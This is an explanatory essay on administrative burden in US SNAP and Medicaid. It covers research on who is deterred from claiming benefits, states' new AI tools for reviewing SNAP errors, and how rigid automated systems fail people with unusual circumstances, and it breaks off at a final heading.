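# Administrative burden and AI agents: how automated services fail people with unusual circumstances

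## What is administrative burden, and where does AI now stand between people and services?

Administrative burden is "an individual's experience of policy implementation as onerous", or, more plainly, finding it hard to deal with the state. The term comes from the study of public administration and applies well beyond welfare, including when people register to vote, apply for citizenship, file a tax return or seek help with college fees. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) adopted this earlier definition and split the experience into three kinds of cost, a framework that many researchers now use.

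Learning costs are the effort of finding out what services exist, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the time, money and work of meeting requirements such as forms, documents and interviews. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy that come with dealing with the state. Baekgaard, Martin and Petersen note in *Experiences of Administrative Burden in Context* (2025) that the three overlap. For example, someone who gets a letter demanding a missing payslip within ten days can lose an afternoon's wages and several nights' sleep.

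Because the definition is based on people's experience, the same form can be a light burden for one person and a heavy one for another. Moynihan and colleagues assume that burdens often serve legitimate purposes, so calling something a burden doesn't mean it is unjustified. The book *Administrative Burden* (Herd and Moynihan, 2018) adds that burdens result from political choices and administrative capacity, and that governments can shift them as well as remove them. In its example, an agency that needs to establish citizenship can take the applicant's word for it, or it can have its own staff check a government database, which keeps the safeguard without requiring the applicant to provide proof. AI can also shift work to software, but that doesn't guarantee that the applicant will have less to do.

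Red tape, sludge and ordeals are easy to confuse with administrative burden. Red tape means rules that take effort to obey but do nothing for their stated purpose, a definition that Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, takes from the public administration scholar Barry Bozeman. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction, in private firms as much as in government. A sensible identity check is therefore a burden, but it is neither red tape nor sludge. Ordeals are burdens that work as a filter. *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, by Moynihan, sets out the theory behind them, which is that people who do not really need a service will drop out if the process is onerous enough. This theory assumes that need decides who persists, but someone who lacks the right document may need the benefit badly and still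 fail.

*The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid* (Roll, Despard and Chun, 2025) measured how common these experiences are by putting seven survey questions, based on the three costs, to about 1,000 low-wage US workers. In the past year, all of them had received, applied for or considered SNAP (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people buy food) or Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). The most common complaint, at 32%, was trouble working out whether their family was eligible. The least common, at 9%, was feeling judged unfairly because of race or ethnicity. Between 20% and 26% of those dealing with SNAP reported trouble with documents, trouble getting to meetings or offices, disrespect from staff, or a feeling of powerlessness. Because the sample consisted of workers, these figures leave out most people too old or too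 ill to work.

Much of the evidence comes from a few rich countries. Baekgaard and colleagues cite a review in which 82% of empirical studies used data from the United States, Western Europe or Australia. Their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found that respondents in the United States and Mexico spent considerably more time on government tasks than those in Britain, Denmark and South Korea. Respondents also associated these tasks with more positive than negative feelings, which surprised the researchers. The three costs are useful terms for describing burden in all five countries, but American figures and the SNAP rules described next should not be generalized to the other four.

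### One application, from first question to renewal

The federal government pays for SNAP benefits, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme, and states or counties run it. Suppose a 30-year-old home-care worker has moved with her six-year-old son into her aunt's flat and wonders whether she can get help with food. This hypothetical case uses the programme's real rules.

Her first question is whether her aunt's wages count against her. That depends on who belongs to her household. eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households*, the current federal regulation, defines a SNAP household as people who live together and customarily buy food and prepare meals together. If the mother and son customarily buy and prepare food separately from the aunt, they are a household of two and the aunt's wages don't count, but if all three do so together, they are a household of three and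 her wages do count.

The regulation overrides the kitchen test for some people who live together. Spouses always count as one household, and so do parents and their children under 22. An adult and a child under 18 also count as one household if the child is under the adult's parental control, even if the adult is not the child's parent. If the care worker had been 21 and moved in with her own mother, they would have counted as one household even if they cooked separately.

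Other provisions loosen the test. A person aged 60 or over who cannot buy and prepare meals because of a permanent disability may, with their spouse, count as a separate household from the people they live with, unless those people's income exceeds 165% of the poverty line. A lodger who pays for a room without meals may also count as a separate household. Foster children count as boarders, so the foster family may include them in its application or leave them out. For living arrangements that these rules do not clearly cover, each state may apply its own policy if it does so fairly and consistently, so the correct answer can differ between states.

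SNAP's household rules illustrate the learning cost. *SNAP household explained*, a guide from Propel, which makes an app for benefit recipients, warns that people who qualify sometimes think they don't because they have misunderstood these rules. Experience with other programmes can add to the confusion. MassLegalServices' *What is a SNAP household or assistance unit?* explains that cash aid and Medicaid in Massachusetts look at who is legally responsible for whom. Someone who learned about households from a Medicaid form has therefore learned the wrong rule for SNAP.

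If she gets past that, she can file at once with only her name, address and signature, and an eligible household's benefits run from the date of application. The full form, though, warns in bold type that officials will check her answers and that she may be prosecuted for knowingly giving false ones. An adult member of the household must sign, under penalty of perjury, that everything in it is true, including the citizenship or immigration status of each person applying. Much of the psychological cost comes from this step. Moynihan and colleagues observe that claiming a benefit can require the kind of evidence about oneself that the state normally demands of people it suspects of breaking the law.

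The next step is an interview with an eligibility worker, the official who handles the case. The interview must happen soon enough for an eligible household to receive benefits within 30 days of filing, or within seven days if it qualifies for expedited service, according to USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews*. The interview is also a chance to fix problems. The eligibility worker's tasks in USDA's *SNAP State Interview Toolkit* include resolving inconsistent information, explaining complex rules and helping the household obtain proof. The care worker can use the interview to explain to a person that she and her aunt share only a kitchen.

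Next she has to verify what she put on the form, which means backing it up with evidence. The New York regulation, reproduced by the Western New York Law Center, makes verification mandatory for identity, date of birth, residency, household size, income, shelter and utility expenses, and several other facts. State of Connecticut staff give applicants a sheet called "Proofs We Need", and everything is due back within ten days of the interview. The lease and the electricity bill for this flat are in the aunt's name. At this stage, compliance costs are highest for people who have few documents or whose documents are in someone else's name.

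After approval, a household must show at recertification that it still qualifies. If its certification period is 12 months or less, an eligibility worker must interview a member of the household at least once every 12 months. Elderly and disabled households may have longer certification periods. All three costs can return at recertification, sometimes under rules that have changed since the first application.

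### Three places where AI now sits

People can encounter AI as soon as they ask a question about a service. By June 2026, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, some states were rolling out AI-assisted chatbots to answer Medicaid members' questions about eligibility. New Hampshire officials were working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim.

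A good chatbot could greatly reduce learning costs at any hour, but a bad one can cause wrongful discouragement, meaning advice or treatment that leads an entitled person not to apply or to give up. If a chatbot wrongly told the care worker that her household included everyone at her address, she might add in her aunt's wages, conclude that she earned too much and leave without applying. The agency would have no record of a refusal, so she would have no decision to appeal.

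Agency-side systems work for the body that provides a service. Some are chatbots that applicants use directly, while others read documents, check eligibility or flag cases for staff out of the applicant's sight. The best-documented deployments of 2026 are of the second kind. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that a Michigan official told state senators in March that the health and human services department had begun using AI to review more SNAP cases. The tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules to look for likely errors or inconsistencies before staff approve a case.

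Michigan's results were 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, or a little under $9 per case reviewed, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026), which draws on reporting by Proof News. Michigan has not disclosed how often the system flags a case wrongly.

Nevada spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that scores potential errors in the state's SNAP caseload by risk, so that staff can check the likeliest mistakes first. SAS says it helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months, and the state says it has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce the state's error rate, over the objections of seven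 members of Congress who called the technology "relatively unproven". Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) described the systems that states are buying as untested.

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that these systems assist staff and that people still make the decisions. That is an important limit on what the software can do directly. But a flag has consequences before anyone makes a decision. In the care worker's case, the software could flag a lease in another name as an inconsistency, and the worker would then probably have to provide more proof by a deadline.

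An applicant-side AI agent acts for the person seeking a service. It is built on a language model and can use tools and take steps by itself, such as searching for a programme or filling in a web form. Webb's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* describes how the British government's AI Studio uses the three costs (learning, compliance and psychological) as prompts for designing such agents, for example by asking how an agent might find a service its user has never heard of or reduce the loss of autonomy. Webb imagines agents handling all three costs on people's behalf, which would also reduce some of the inequality in who gets services. He presents this as a long-term "Moon-shot", with experiments under way, so there is much less public evidence about these agents than about the systems that states have bought. One difficulty is already clear. Under SNAP's perjury clause,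 the adult who signs the form is responsible for the agent's mistakes, such as wrongly entering a household of three because three people share an address.

### Why states are buying now

US states have a financial reason to reduce errors in SNAP benefits. The payment error rate is the percentage of benefits that a state overpays or underpays, mostly because of mistakes by applicants or staff. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. The federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits, but under the tax-and-spending law of July 2025, states with error rates of 6% or more must pay a share from October 2027. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that the share is 5% of benefit costs for rates between 6% and 8%, 10% for rates between 8% and 10%, and 15% above that. Missouri, at 8.7%, could owe about $150 million a year.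 Nine states had rates below 6%. The states with the highest rates, 13.34% or more, get extra time before they have to pay.

Small improvements near a threshold are worth a lot of money. Nevada's error rate was about 6.5%, among the ten lowest in the country, and The Nevada Independent reports that missing the 6% mark would cost the state roughly $50 million a year. Alongside the new software, the state has begun to require proof of rent and utility costs and to review each recipient's eligibility twice a year instead of once. These measures may well reduce errors, but they also add to the compliance burden on every household, including the great majority whose payments were correct.

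The main rate counts underpayments but leaves out wrongful denials, in which someone entitled to a benefit is refused it or has it ended. USDA measures those separately. Paying an eligible family too little therefore worsens a state's rate, but wrongly turning the family away does not. This matters even if nobody intends harm, because when staff or software handle a case that is hard to verify, approving it could worsen the rate, while refusing it carries no such risk.

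The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan was worried about files that are hard to verify. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reported that the group wanted to know what evidence the state had that its system worked, and whether it made mistakes "particularly when reviewing complicated applications or second-language speaker applications". Michigan's published totals don't show how often the system fails in unusual cases. A system could be right about nearly all of 17,500 files and still be wrong about most of those like the care worker's.

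## What has research found about who is stopped by burdens?

Economists studied who gives up on benefits long before states began buying AI to check SNAP cases. Their best studies compare people who faced different burdens for reasons unrelated to how much help they needed, such as which letter they were randomly sent or when their interview was scheduled. If fewer people in the group with the heavier burden get the benefit, the burden is probably the cause.

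### Learning costs

The earned income tax credit is a US payment to low-paid workers, claimed on their tax return. About 25% of eligible people fail to claim it, and the typical non-claimant loses about $1,096, or 33 days' income. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to find out why. They wrote to all 35,050 tax filers in California who appeared to qualify for the 2009 credit but had not claimed it, even after a first reminder. To claim, people only had to sign a one-page worksheet and post it back in a stamped envelope.

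The researchers sent people different versions of the letter at random. Of those who got the control version, 14% claimed. A cleaner layout or a shorter worksheet raised that to 23%, and adding the range of possible payments to the headline raised it to 31%. Messages meant to reduce stigma made no difference, nor did telling people that the form was quick or that mistakes carried little risk. In a separate survey of about 3,000 people on low to moderate incomes, the better letters changed what readers believed about whether they qualified and how much they would get.

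Only about 35% of non-claimants file a tax return. Bhargava and Manoli estimate that sending their most effective letters to all of these filers would reduce overall non-claiming only from 25% to 22%.

*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) measured how much help with applying matters to people who know they probably qualify. The study chose about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who received Medicaid but not SNAP, and who therefore probably qualified for SNAP. In 2012, only 42% of eligible older people received SNAP, compared with 83% of all eligible people, although it was worth about 15% of an eligible older household's income.

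A third of the people in the trial heard nothing. The state wrote to another third that they probably qualified for SNAP, and gave them a number to call. The rest got almost the same letter, but with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit organisation. Its staff filled in callers' applications over the phone, helped them collect documents and dealt with the state's follow-up questions. Nine months later, 6% of those who had heard nothing were receiving SNAP, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those offered help.

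About 30% of people called regardless of which number they had, so the extra seven points probably came from the help itself rather than the promise of it. Help cost about $60 per additional enrollee, compared with $20 for the letter alone. The other 70% never called, so they received no help.

### Compliance costs

The Social Security Administration, which runs federal disability benefits, has field offices where staff help people file claims. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the closing of 118 of these offices by comparing areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. After a closing, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10% and successful claims fell by 16%. Both declines lasted at least two years and were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

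Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at neighbouring offices, 42% to other burdens of switching offices and only 4% to driving distance. The crowding seems mild, as the average wait for people who walked in rose by 4.8 minutes and processing took 3.4 days longer. But people on the edge of applying behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour, which suggests that something besides lost time also deterred them.

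Renewals show compliance costs more clearly, because people who already receive a benefit know it exists. Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, analysed roughly 40,000 SNAP recertification cases in San Francisco. More than half of the city's cases failed recertification, but half of those households were back on SNAP within months, which suggests that many had qualified all along.

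To test this, the researchers used the city's method of scheduling interviews. Staff assigned dates by working down a list of case numbers, so the dates were effectively random. Every household had to finish the process by the end of the month, whatever its interview date. Someone who missed an early interview had up to four weeks to rebook, while someone who missed a late one might have only a few days.

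SNAP households with an interview date at the end of the month were 11 percentage points less likely to recertify than those with a date at the start, a drop of 22%. The interview date does not affect whether a household qualifies, so a process that removed only ineligible households would have produced no gap. Households that failed to recertify because of a late date lost almost $600 on average over the following year. Most soon returned to SNAP, but a quarter stayed off for more than a year.

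The largest recent example comes from Medicaid. During the covid-19 pandemic, the federal government paid states extra to keep nearly everyone enrolled. States resumed full eligibility checks in April 2023. *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that by September 2024 states had completed 89 million reviews and dropped 26.8 million people from Medicaid and the related children's programme. About 70% of those dropped, nearly 19 million people, lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as not returning information in time.

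GAO notes that some of those 19 million people still qualified and some didn't, but nobody knows how many. About 14% of the people states dropped between April and December 2023 had re-enrolled by March 2024. That figure is a poor estimate of how many were wrongly dropped, because some who returned may have newly qualified and some who still qualified may never have reapplied. At least 3.5 million people got insurance through the public marketplaces, and the study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found only a modest rise in the number of uninsured people.

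The differences between states are easier to interpret. Maine dropped 8% of the people it reviewed and Montana dropped 53%. Maine had paused procedural removals for a year, which accounts for part of the gap. States also differed in how often they renewed coverage using data they already held, such as income records from SNAP, without asking the enrollee for anything. In *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes*, Tolbert and Corallo (2024) found that these automatic renewals made up at least 90% of renewals in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island, but 11% or less in Pennsylvania and Texas. Five of the six states with the lowest losses used them for more than 65% of renewals. Eligibility rules also differ between states, so automatic renewal can't explain the whole gap.

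### Psychological costs

Unemployment and poverty are stressful, which makes it hard to tell how much of a claimant's distress comes from the benefit system. Baekgaard, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) had an unusual chance to separate these causes in *Reducing Compliance Demands in Government Benefit Programs Improves the Psychological Well-Being*. Unemployed people in Denmark normally have to apply for several jobs a week, record their efforts online and attend meetings, and they can lose benefits if they don't. On 12 March 2020, as the country went into lockdown, the government suspended all of these demands.

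The researchers already had surveys under way. They compared 1,041 responses that people with unemployment insurance gave before the suspension with 1,573 given after it. They also surveyed 784 people on social benefits, a separate scheme. Because lockdown changed much else in people's lives, they ran a third study in April, in which they randomly assigned 996 insured people to read about the suspended demands either before or after answering questions about how they felt.

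People's sense of autonomy rose in all three studies, and stress fell in two. The evidence for reduced stigma was weak. The effects in the April experiment were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but they came from reading a few paragraphs about a change that had already happened. Everyone in these studies was already receiving benefits, so the results don't show how many people avoid claiming them out of shame.

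### Why the same form costs some people more

Christensen and colleagues argued in 2020 that poverty, illness and old age, which can lead people to need help, also use up the mental resources that paperwork requires, such as planning ahead and persisting when a task gets frustrating. Someone short of these resources will tend to deal with whatever is most urgent, and may put off a renewal form due next month until it is too late.

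In *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality*, Martin, Delaney and Doyle (2022) studied 2,243 British adults, who spent an average of about an hour a day on administrative tasks, from bills to tax. Those in poor health or with money worries felt worse while doing these tasks, especially when the task was tied to their difficulty, such as claiming a benefit. Adding steps to a hypothetical claim made people less likely to say they would finish it, especially if they were in poor health.

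*Administrative Burdens* (Halling 2023), a thesis that includes an early version of Halling's review with Baekgaard, lists the groups that studies have found to be more prone to burdens: people with few resources, women, sick people, ethnic minorities, and people with low administrative literacy, meaning the ability to understand official information and deal with offices. The published review found only three studies that used data from more than one country. The pattern is common but not universal, since Baekgaard and colleagues cite one recent study with a contrary result on who bears the most burden.

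Poor health makes paperwork harder, but states ended or limited coverage for only 3% of Medicaid enrollees who received care at home, compared with 18% of enrollees in general. Federal officials said this was because a disability is less likely to change than an income, and because people with carers are more likely to have help with the forms.

### Do ordeals screen out the right people?

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a burden can be useful if it falls more heavily on people who need the benefit less. Suppose claiming a $150 payment takes five hours in a queue. Those hours are worth $50 to someone who earns $10 an hour and $200 to someone who earns $40. Only the lower earner queues, so the money goes to the poorer person without the government having to check anyone's income.

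Who drops out depends on the kind of burden. If the queue is replaced with a form that takes the higher earner one hour, at a cost of $40, and the lower earner, who reads with difficulty, 20 hours, at a cost of $200, then the lower earner, who needs the benefit more, drops out. Misjudging the benefit can have the same effect. In Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's model, people weigh the cost of applying against the benefit as they perceive it, (1 + ε)B, where B is the true amount and ε is their error. Someone with an ε of −0.5 expects half of what they would get, and may not apply even when the benefit is worth much more than the cost of applying.

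The office closings are evidence against the ordeals argument. Deshpande and Li say a burden improves targeting if it raises the share of applicants who succeed. After the closings, successful claims fell to 84% of their earlier level and applications to 90%, so the success rate fell to about 93% of its earlier level. Each postcode area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 successful claims per quarter. Roughly four in five of the missing applicants would therefore have qualified, unless the loss of help also led to refusals among people who did apply.

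Two other studies had similar results. Bhargava and Manoli found that complicated letters did the most harm to the poorest people in their sample. In the published version of their San Francisco paper, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) report that households that lost SNAP because of a late interview date were as needy as the average participant.

The Pennsylvania trial gave the opposite result. The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help qualified for smaller payments than those who enrolled without either, which means they had higher net incomes. They were also less sick and more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. An Indonesian field experiment by Alatas and colleagues (2016), which Deshpande and Li summarise, also supports Nichols and Zeckhauser. When the government made households apply in person instead of enrolling them automatically, those that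 stayed away were disproportionately better-off.

A trip to an office resembles the queue in the example, so the Indonesian result fits the theory well. The Pennsylvania result is harder to explain, because the help there was with paperwork. Part of the explanation is that the 70% who never called looked needier than those who did. The letters drew in the people who were easiest to reach, which doesn't show that the paperwork was keeping out those who needed help least. The additional enrollees were also poor enough to qualify for SNAP, so they were "less needy" only compared with others who were entitled to it.

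On this evidence, ordeals can improve targeting when they mainly take time and better-off people are more likely to decide they aren't worth the bother. Burdens that require reading, planning or rebooking have a worse record.

### Criticisms of the burden framework

Defining a burden as an experience makes it hard to measure. Hansen and Halling, in *Not Just the Rules*, found that people report less burden when the outcome is in their favor. An agency will therefore record a lighter burden if it surveys successful applicants than if it surveys people it has refused, even when both groups filled in the same form. This may partly explain why people in the five-country survey by Baekgaard and colleagues reported more positive than negative feelings about official tasks, although the survey didn't test this explanation.

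One reply is to measure something more concrete. Daigneault (2024), cited by Baekgaard and colleagues, argues that time spent on administrative tasks is an important indicator of burden. But time can understate the burden on people who give up, since someone who abandons a form after five minutes spends less time on it than someone who finishes. The Danish studies of 2021 instead separated the state's demands from people's reactions to them, so that researchers can change a demand and see whether the reactions change too.

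The evidence on stigma is especially weak. The tax-credit letters that tried to reduce stigma had no effect, but people claim that credit privately through the tax system, so there was probably little stigma to reduce. We can infer little from this result about the stigma of paying for groceries with a benefit card.

A more serious objection is that many burdens exist to keep payments accurate or prevent fraud. Tolbert and Corallo acknowledge that keeping everyone on Medicaid during the pandemic raised spending and covered people who may no longer have qualified. Some of the San Francisco households that failed recertification must also have been ineligible. Researchers who study burdens mostly accept this, but reply that a check should be judged by how well it separates eligible from ineligible people. A late interview date does not help separate them, while an automatic Medicaid renewal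 checks eligibility without requiring the enrollee to do anything.

Deshpande and Li also weighed the harm to people who lost benefits against the savings on offices, processing and payments to people who should not get them. Under the current medical standard, the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. When they assumed that only people with the most severe disabilities deserve benefits, the closings produced a net gain. Researchers can't determine from take-up data which standard is right.

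The framework's predictions also sometimes fail. Halling studied a Danish rule that made some immigrants pay for interpreters at medical appointments. The rule should have led to fewer visits, but it didn't. He suggests that doctors softened the rule by letting relatives interpret. Staff can make the burden people experience lighter or heavier than the written policy implies.

### What carries over to AI services

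None of these studies tested a system built on a language model. The Pennsylvania trial comes closest, because Benefits Data Trust's staff asked questions, filled in the form, gathered documents and followed up with the agency, all of which an applicant-side agent could do. A competent agent could plausibly raise enrolment too, but whether it would add as much as the human helpers did is unknown. An agent that helps only people who contact it would also miss many of those who never called.

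Chatbots can readily apply the lesson of the tax-credit letters by telling people in plain words that they may qualify and for roughly how much. But if a line about money can raise claims from 23% to 31%, a chatbot that wrongly and confidently tells people they don't qualify could well lower claims. Bhargava and Manoli did not measure that effect because they sent only accurate information.

Automatic Medicaid renewal already operates nationwide, and it spared people the paperwork in more than 37 million renewals. But when a state's records don't show whether someone qualifies, that person has to complete a form by a deadline. This group probably includes many people with irregular work or complicated families. Better software could shrink the group, but the people left in it would be the hardest cases. The problem is pressing because, according to the Mississippi Free Press, states must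 enforce further Medicaid requirements from 1 January 2027.

The Danish findings apply less easily to AI agents. The people studied felt better after the government dropped its demands, whereas an agent that completes someone's weekly job reports leaves the demand and the penalty in place. The agent might reduce stress without restoring any sense of control, and it could add new burdens, such as checking its work.

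In a survey experiment by Halling and Niels Bjørn Petersen, frontline staff eased their demands and made an extra effort when citizens told them how stressful the process was. An automated system can respond this way only if its designers allow for it.

These researchers also grouped people by income, health, education or language, not by how unusual their circumstances were. The San Francisco study can show that a late interview makes the average household more likely to lose its benefits, but not how much more time the care worker would need than her neighbours. She may need a letter from her aunt before she can prove where she lives, which could add two days or two weeks.

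## Why do standard procedures fail people with unusual circumstances?

The care worker's life is fairly ordinary, but a standard procedure can fail her because her lease and electricity bill are in her aunt's name. Circumstances can be atypical in three senses: they may be rare in the population, impossible to enter in a form or fit under a rule (however many people share them), or rare in the data that a model learned from. The remedies differ. For example, adding a field to a form won't help a model that has seen few similar cases.

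Having only one name is unusual in the United States but not in Indonesia. An online form that requires a surname keeps people with one name from applying, before anyone tries to match their records, even though SNAP requires only a name, an address and a signature to start an application. A language model's training data probably includes a lot about people with one name, such as the Indonesian presidents Sukarno and Suharto, but very few American benefit applications from them.

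Children raised by grandparents are not especially rare, and SNAP's parental-control rule covers them, but a system designed around parents may still fail to accommodate the grandparent. Norway's child benefit system finds eligible parents in the national resident register and pays most of them automatically. *Digitization or equality* (Larsson, 2020) found that automatic payment doesn't reach everyone, and that automation can create burdens for the people it leaves out. The system could easily miss a grandparent who has taken over a child's care without any change in the register.

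The gaps are surprising because the Norwegian rules are simple and the register holds enough data for most cases. Larsson and Haldar (2021), in *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, argue that officials face a trade-off between making automation precise, including everyone and serving the welfare policy that the government chose. An agency could make its system precise and inclusive by paying whoever the register lists as a parent, but then the register's contents, rather than the government's policy, would determine who gets paid.

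Stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, are rare almost everywhere. If a form's nationality menu lists only countries, they can't answer it truthfully. Leaving out statelessness is a design choice, since the Belgian interior ministry's 2025 instructions for the population register have separate headings for statelessness and for a temporary absence of nationality (IBZ, 2025). A stateless person may also hold an ordinary residence permit, so a rule based on immigration status could give a clear answer even though the nationality field can't. An AI model's training data may include plenty of law about statelessness but hardly any real decisions about a stateless person's food benefits.

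### How rare traits add up

Situations that are each rare can together make up a large share of an agency's cases, which is why people speak of a "long tail". Suppose 20 traits can each upset a standard procedure, each affects 3% of people, and having one makes a person no more or less likely to have another. The chance of not having a given trait is 0.97, so the chance of having none of them is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54%. The share of people with at least one is therefore

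1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how many traits one counts. Five traits give 14% and fifty give 78%. A trait should count only if some step of the procedure depends on it. Having only one name matters when a form requires a surname, but it may not matter at all to an interviewer.

In reality, traits tend to cluster. A recent immigrant is more likely than other people to have foreign documents, a name that doesn't fit the form and a room in a relative's flat. Clustering leaves the average at 0.6 traits per person but concentrates the traits in fewer people. The share of people with at least one of the 20 traits would be only 3% if the same 3% of people had all of them, and 60% if nobody had more than one.

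A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose a tenth of the population has a 21% chance of each trait and everyone else has a 1% chance, so that each trait still affects 3% of people overall. Now only 26% of people have at least one trait. But in the high-risk tenth, the average person has about four, and 94% have two or more. Their problems can also compound. For example, someone whose name doesn't fit the form may also lack the document that would explain why. A check that tests one unusual trait at a time would miss these combinations.

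### Officials who bend the rules

Before computers, an unusual case usually reached a person. In a 1980 book, the political scientist Michael Lipsky called welfare workers, police officers and other front-line staff "street-level bureaucrats". They have discretion to decide whether a rule applies and how to interpret it. Lipsky argued that their decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Zacka (2018), who did eight months of fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, explains that their instructions are often vague or contradictory, so they have to work out what to do.

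*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials in the Dutch student grants office used discretion. Officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. If a student's parents were shopkeepers without proper accounts, an official might estimate their income, so a family without the standard evidence could still get a decision.

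The same freedom let officials act on prejudice. They could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Discretion helped some people with unusual circumstances, but it also made the result depend on which official handled the case.

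### How discretion moved into software

The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. To print decisions from a template, the office had to sort them into fixed categories. This required a standard method of assessment, which determined the facts the office would collect. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the students' forms and the computer made the decisions. A person assessed a case only if the student formally objected.

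Each of these steps made sense for an office with a growing number of applicants, but together they removed the point at which a student could mention something the form didn't cover.

In the Netherlands, a public prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system introduced in 1990, cameras photographed number plates, a computer sent out fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed that reduction.

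Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to the people who design the software. A designer has to decide what a vague legal term means and write that meaning into the program, which applies it to everyone. Designers can get this wrong. For example, a Dutch administrative court rejected the student finance system's interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. Designers also make these choices before an unusual applicant turns up. Bovens and Zouridis call the result "digital rigidity" and consider it a new form of arbitrariness, because a system that ignores circumstances can produce absurd decisions.

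They also acknowledge gains. A computer can't be swayed by seeing that an applicant came by car. Research they cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the software covered only part of the decision and staff relied on it too heavily. SNAP offices whose tools flag only some kinds of error could have the same problem.

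One remedy is a hardship clause, which lets an official depart from a rule when applying it would be plainly unjust. Another is a guarantee that a staff member will look at someone's individual situation on request. Both help only people who know they can ask.

Since then, many agencies have passed the clerk's job to the applicant. Rydén and de Andrade (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Digital Self-Service*, interviewed 24 people applying for benefits at offices in Norway and Brazil. Drawing on earlier research, they note that digital services mostly help people in standard situations, while standard forms don't fit more complex lives. One person in Brazil couldn't tell whether a mistake in the app had caused a relative's registry problem. Another dealt with the office through a broker, who called the service charity but expected a tithe to the church once the benefit arrived. In Norway, one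 applicant found the online form easy but still needed to talk to someone. The sample is small and probably leaves out people for whom the online service worked well, because the researchers recruited at offices.

There is also evidence against the idea that software limits what officials can do. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2023) found that automation reduced the discretion officials felt they had, but found no evidence that it curtailed what they did. It made their style of enforcement both more legalistic and more accommodating. This result applies to systems in which an official still handles the case. It is less reassuring about systems like the student grants office after 1986, where no official handled a case unless the student objected.

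### When many agencies share one record

Rigid systems can do more damage when they share data. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Data management* (2019) describes the principle behind the country's basic registers as "single entry, multiple use". The government asks for a fact once and uses it for many decisions, so most people no longer have to keep giving the same information.

In *The digital cage*, Peeters and Widlak (2018) studied how the data system behind the Dutch civil registry can exclude people from services. Their book of the same name follows several citizens, including Esther, whose work takes her abroad. According to Widlak's (2018) summary of her case in *The Digital Cage*, she loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote, when she is away too often. A parking office that relies on a shared record can withdraw a permit without considering why the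 holder was away.

Another woman in the book, Saskia, had her car stolen. Her problems began with a registration error by the police rather than the civil registry, but they spread in a similar way. The government still required her to have the car inspected. She couldn't, so it fined her, and she fell into debt. *Administrative errors and the burden of correction and consequence* (Widlak and Peeters, 2020) uses her case to show how sharing data among organisations worsens the consequences of a mistake, which people face in addition to the effort of getting it corrected.

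An official could in principle notice that a woman can't bring in her stolen car. But according to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The Dutch Digital Infrastructure Part 2*, Dutch authorities treat registry data as decisive and ignore relevant information outside the databases. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy warned in 2011 that the government assumed its data were reliable and left citizens to deal with the problems when they weren't. Nouws (2022) calls a system a "digital cage" when it is so rigid that automation creates its own reality.

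Even accurate data can mislead when they move between agencies. *We are not our data* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, points out that one organisation may use "income" to mean a monthly salary while another includes benefits. It warns that a benefit with no consequences in one setting can lead to a wrongful rejection in another. Other people have no suitable entry in the records at all. *Including the most excluded* explains that homeless people fit the criteria of civil registries poorly, and that losing an address restricts their access to services that might help them find a home.

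The United States has no national population register, so a single error is less likely to spread as far as it would in a country that has one. But states do reuse records, for example when they renew Medicaid automatically using income data from SNAP, which counts households differently.

### Deciding a case that nobody foresaw

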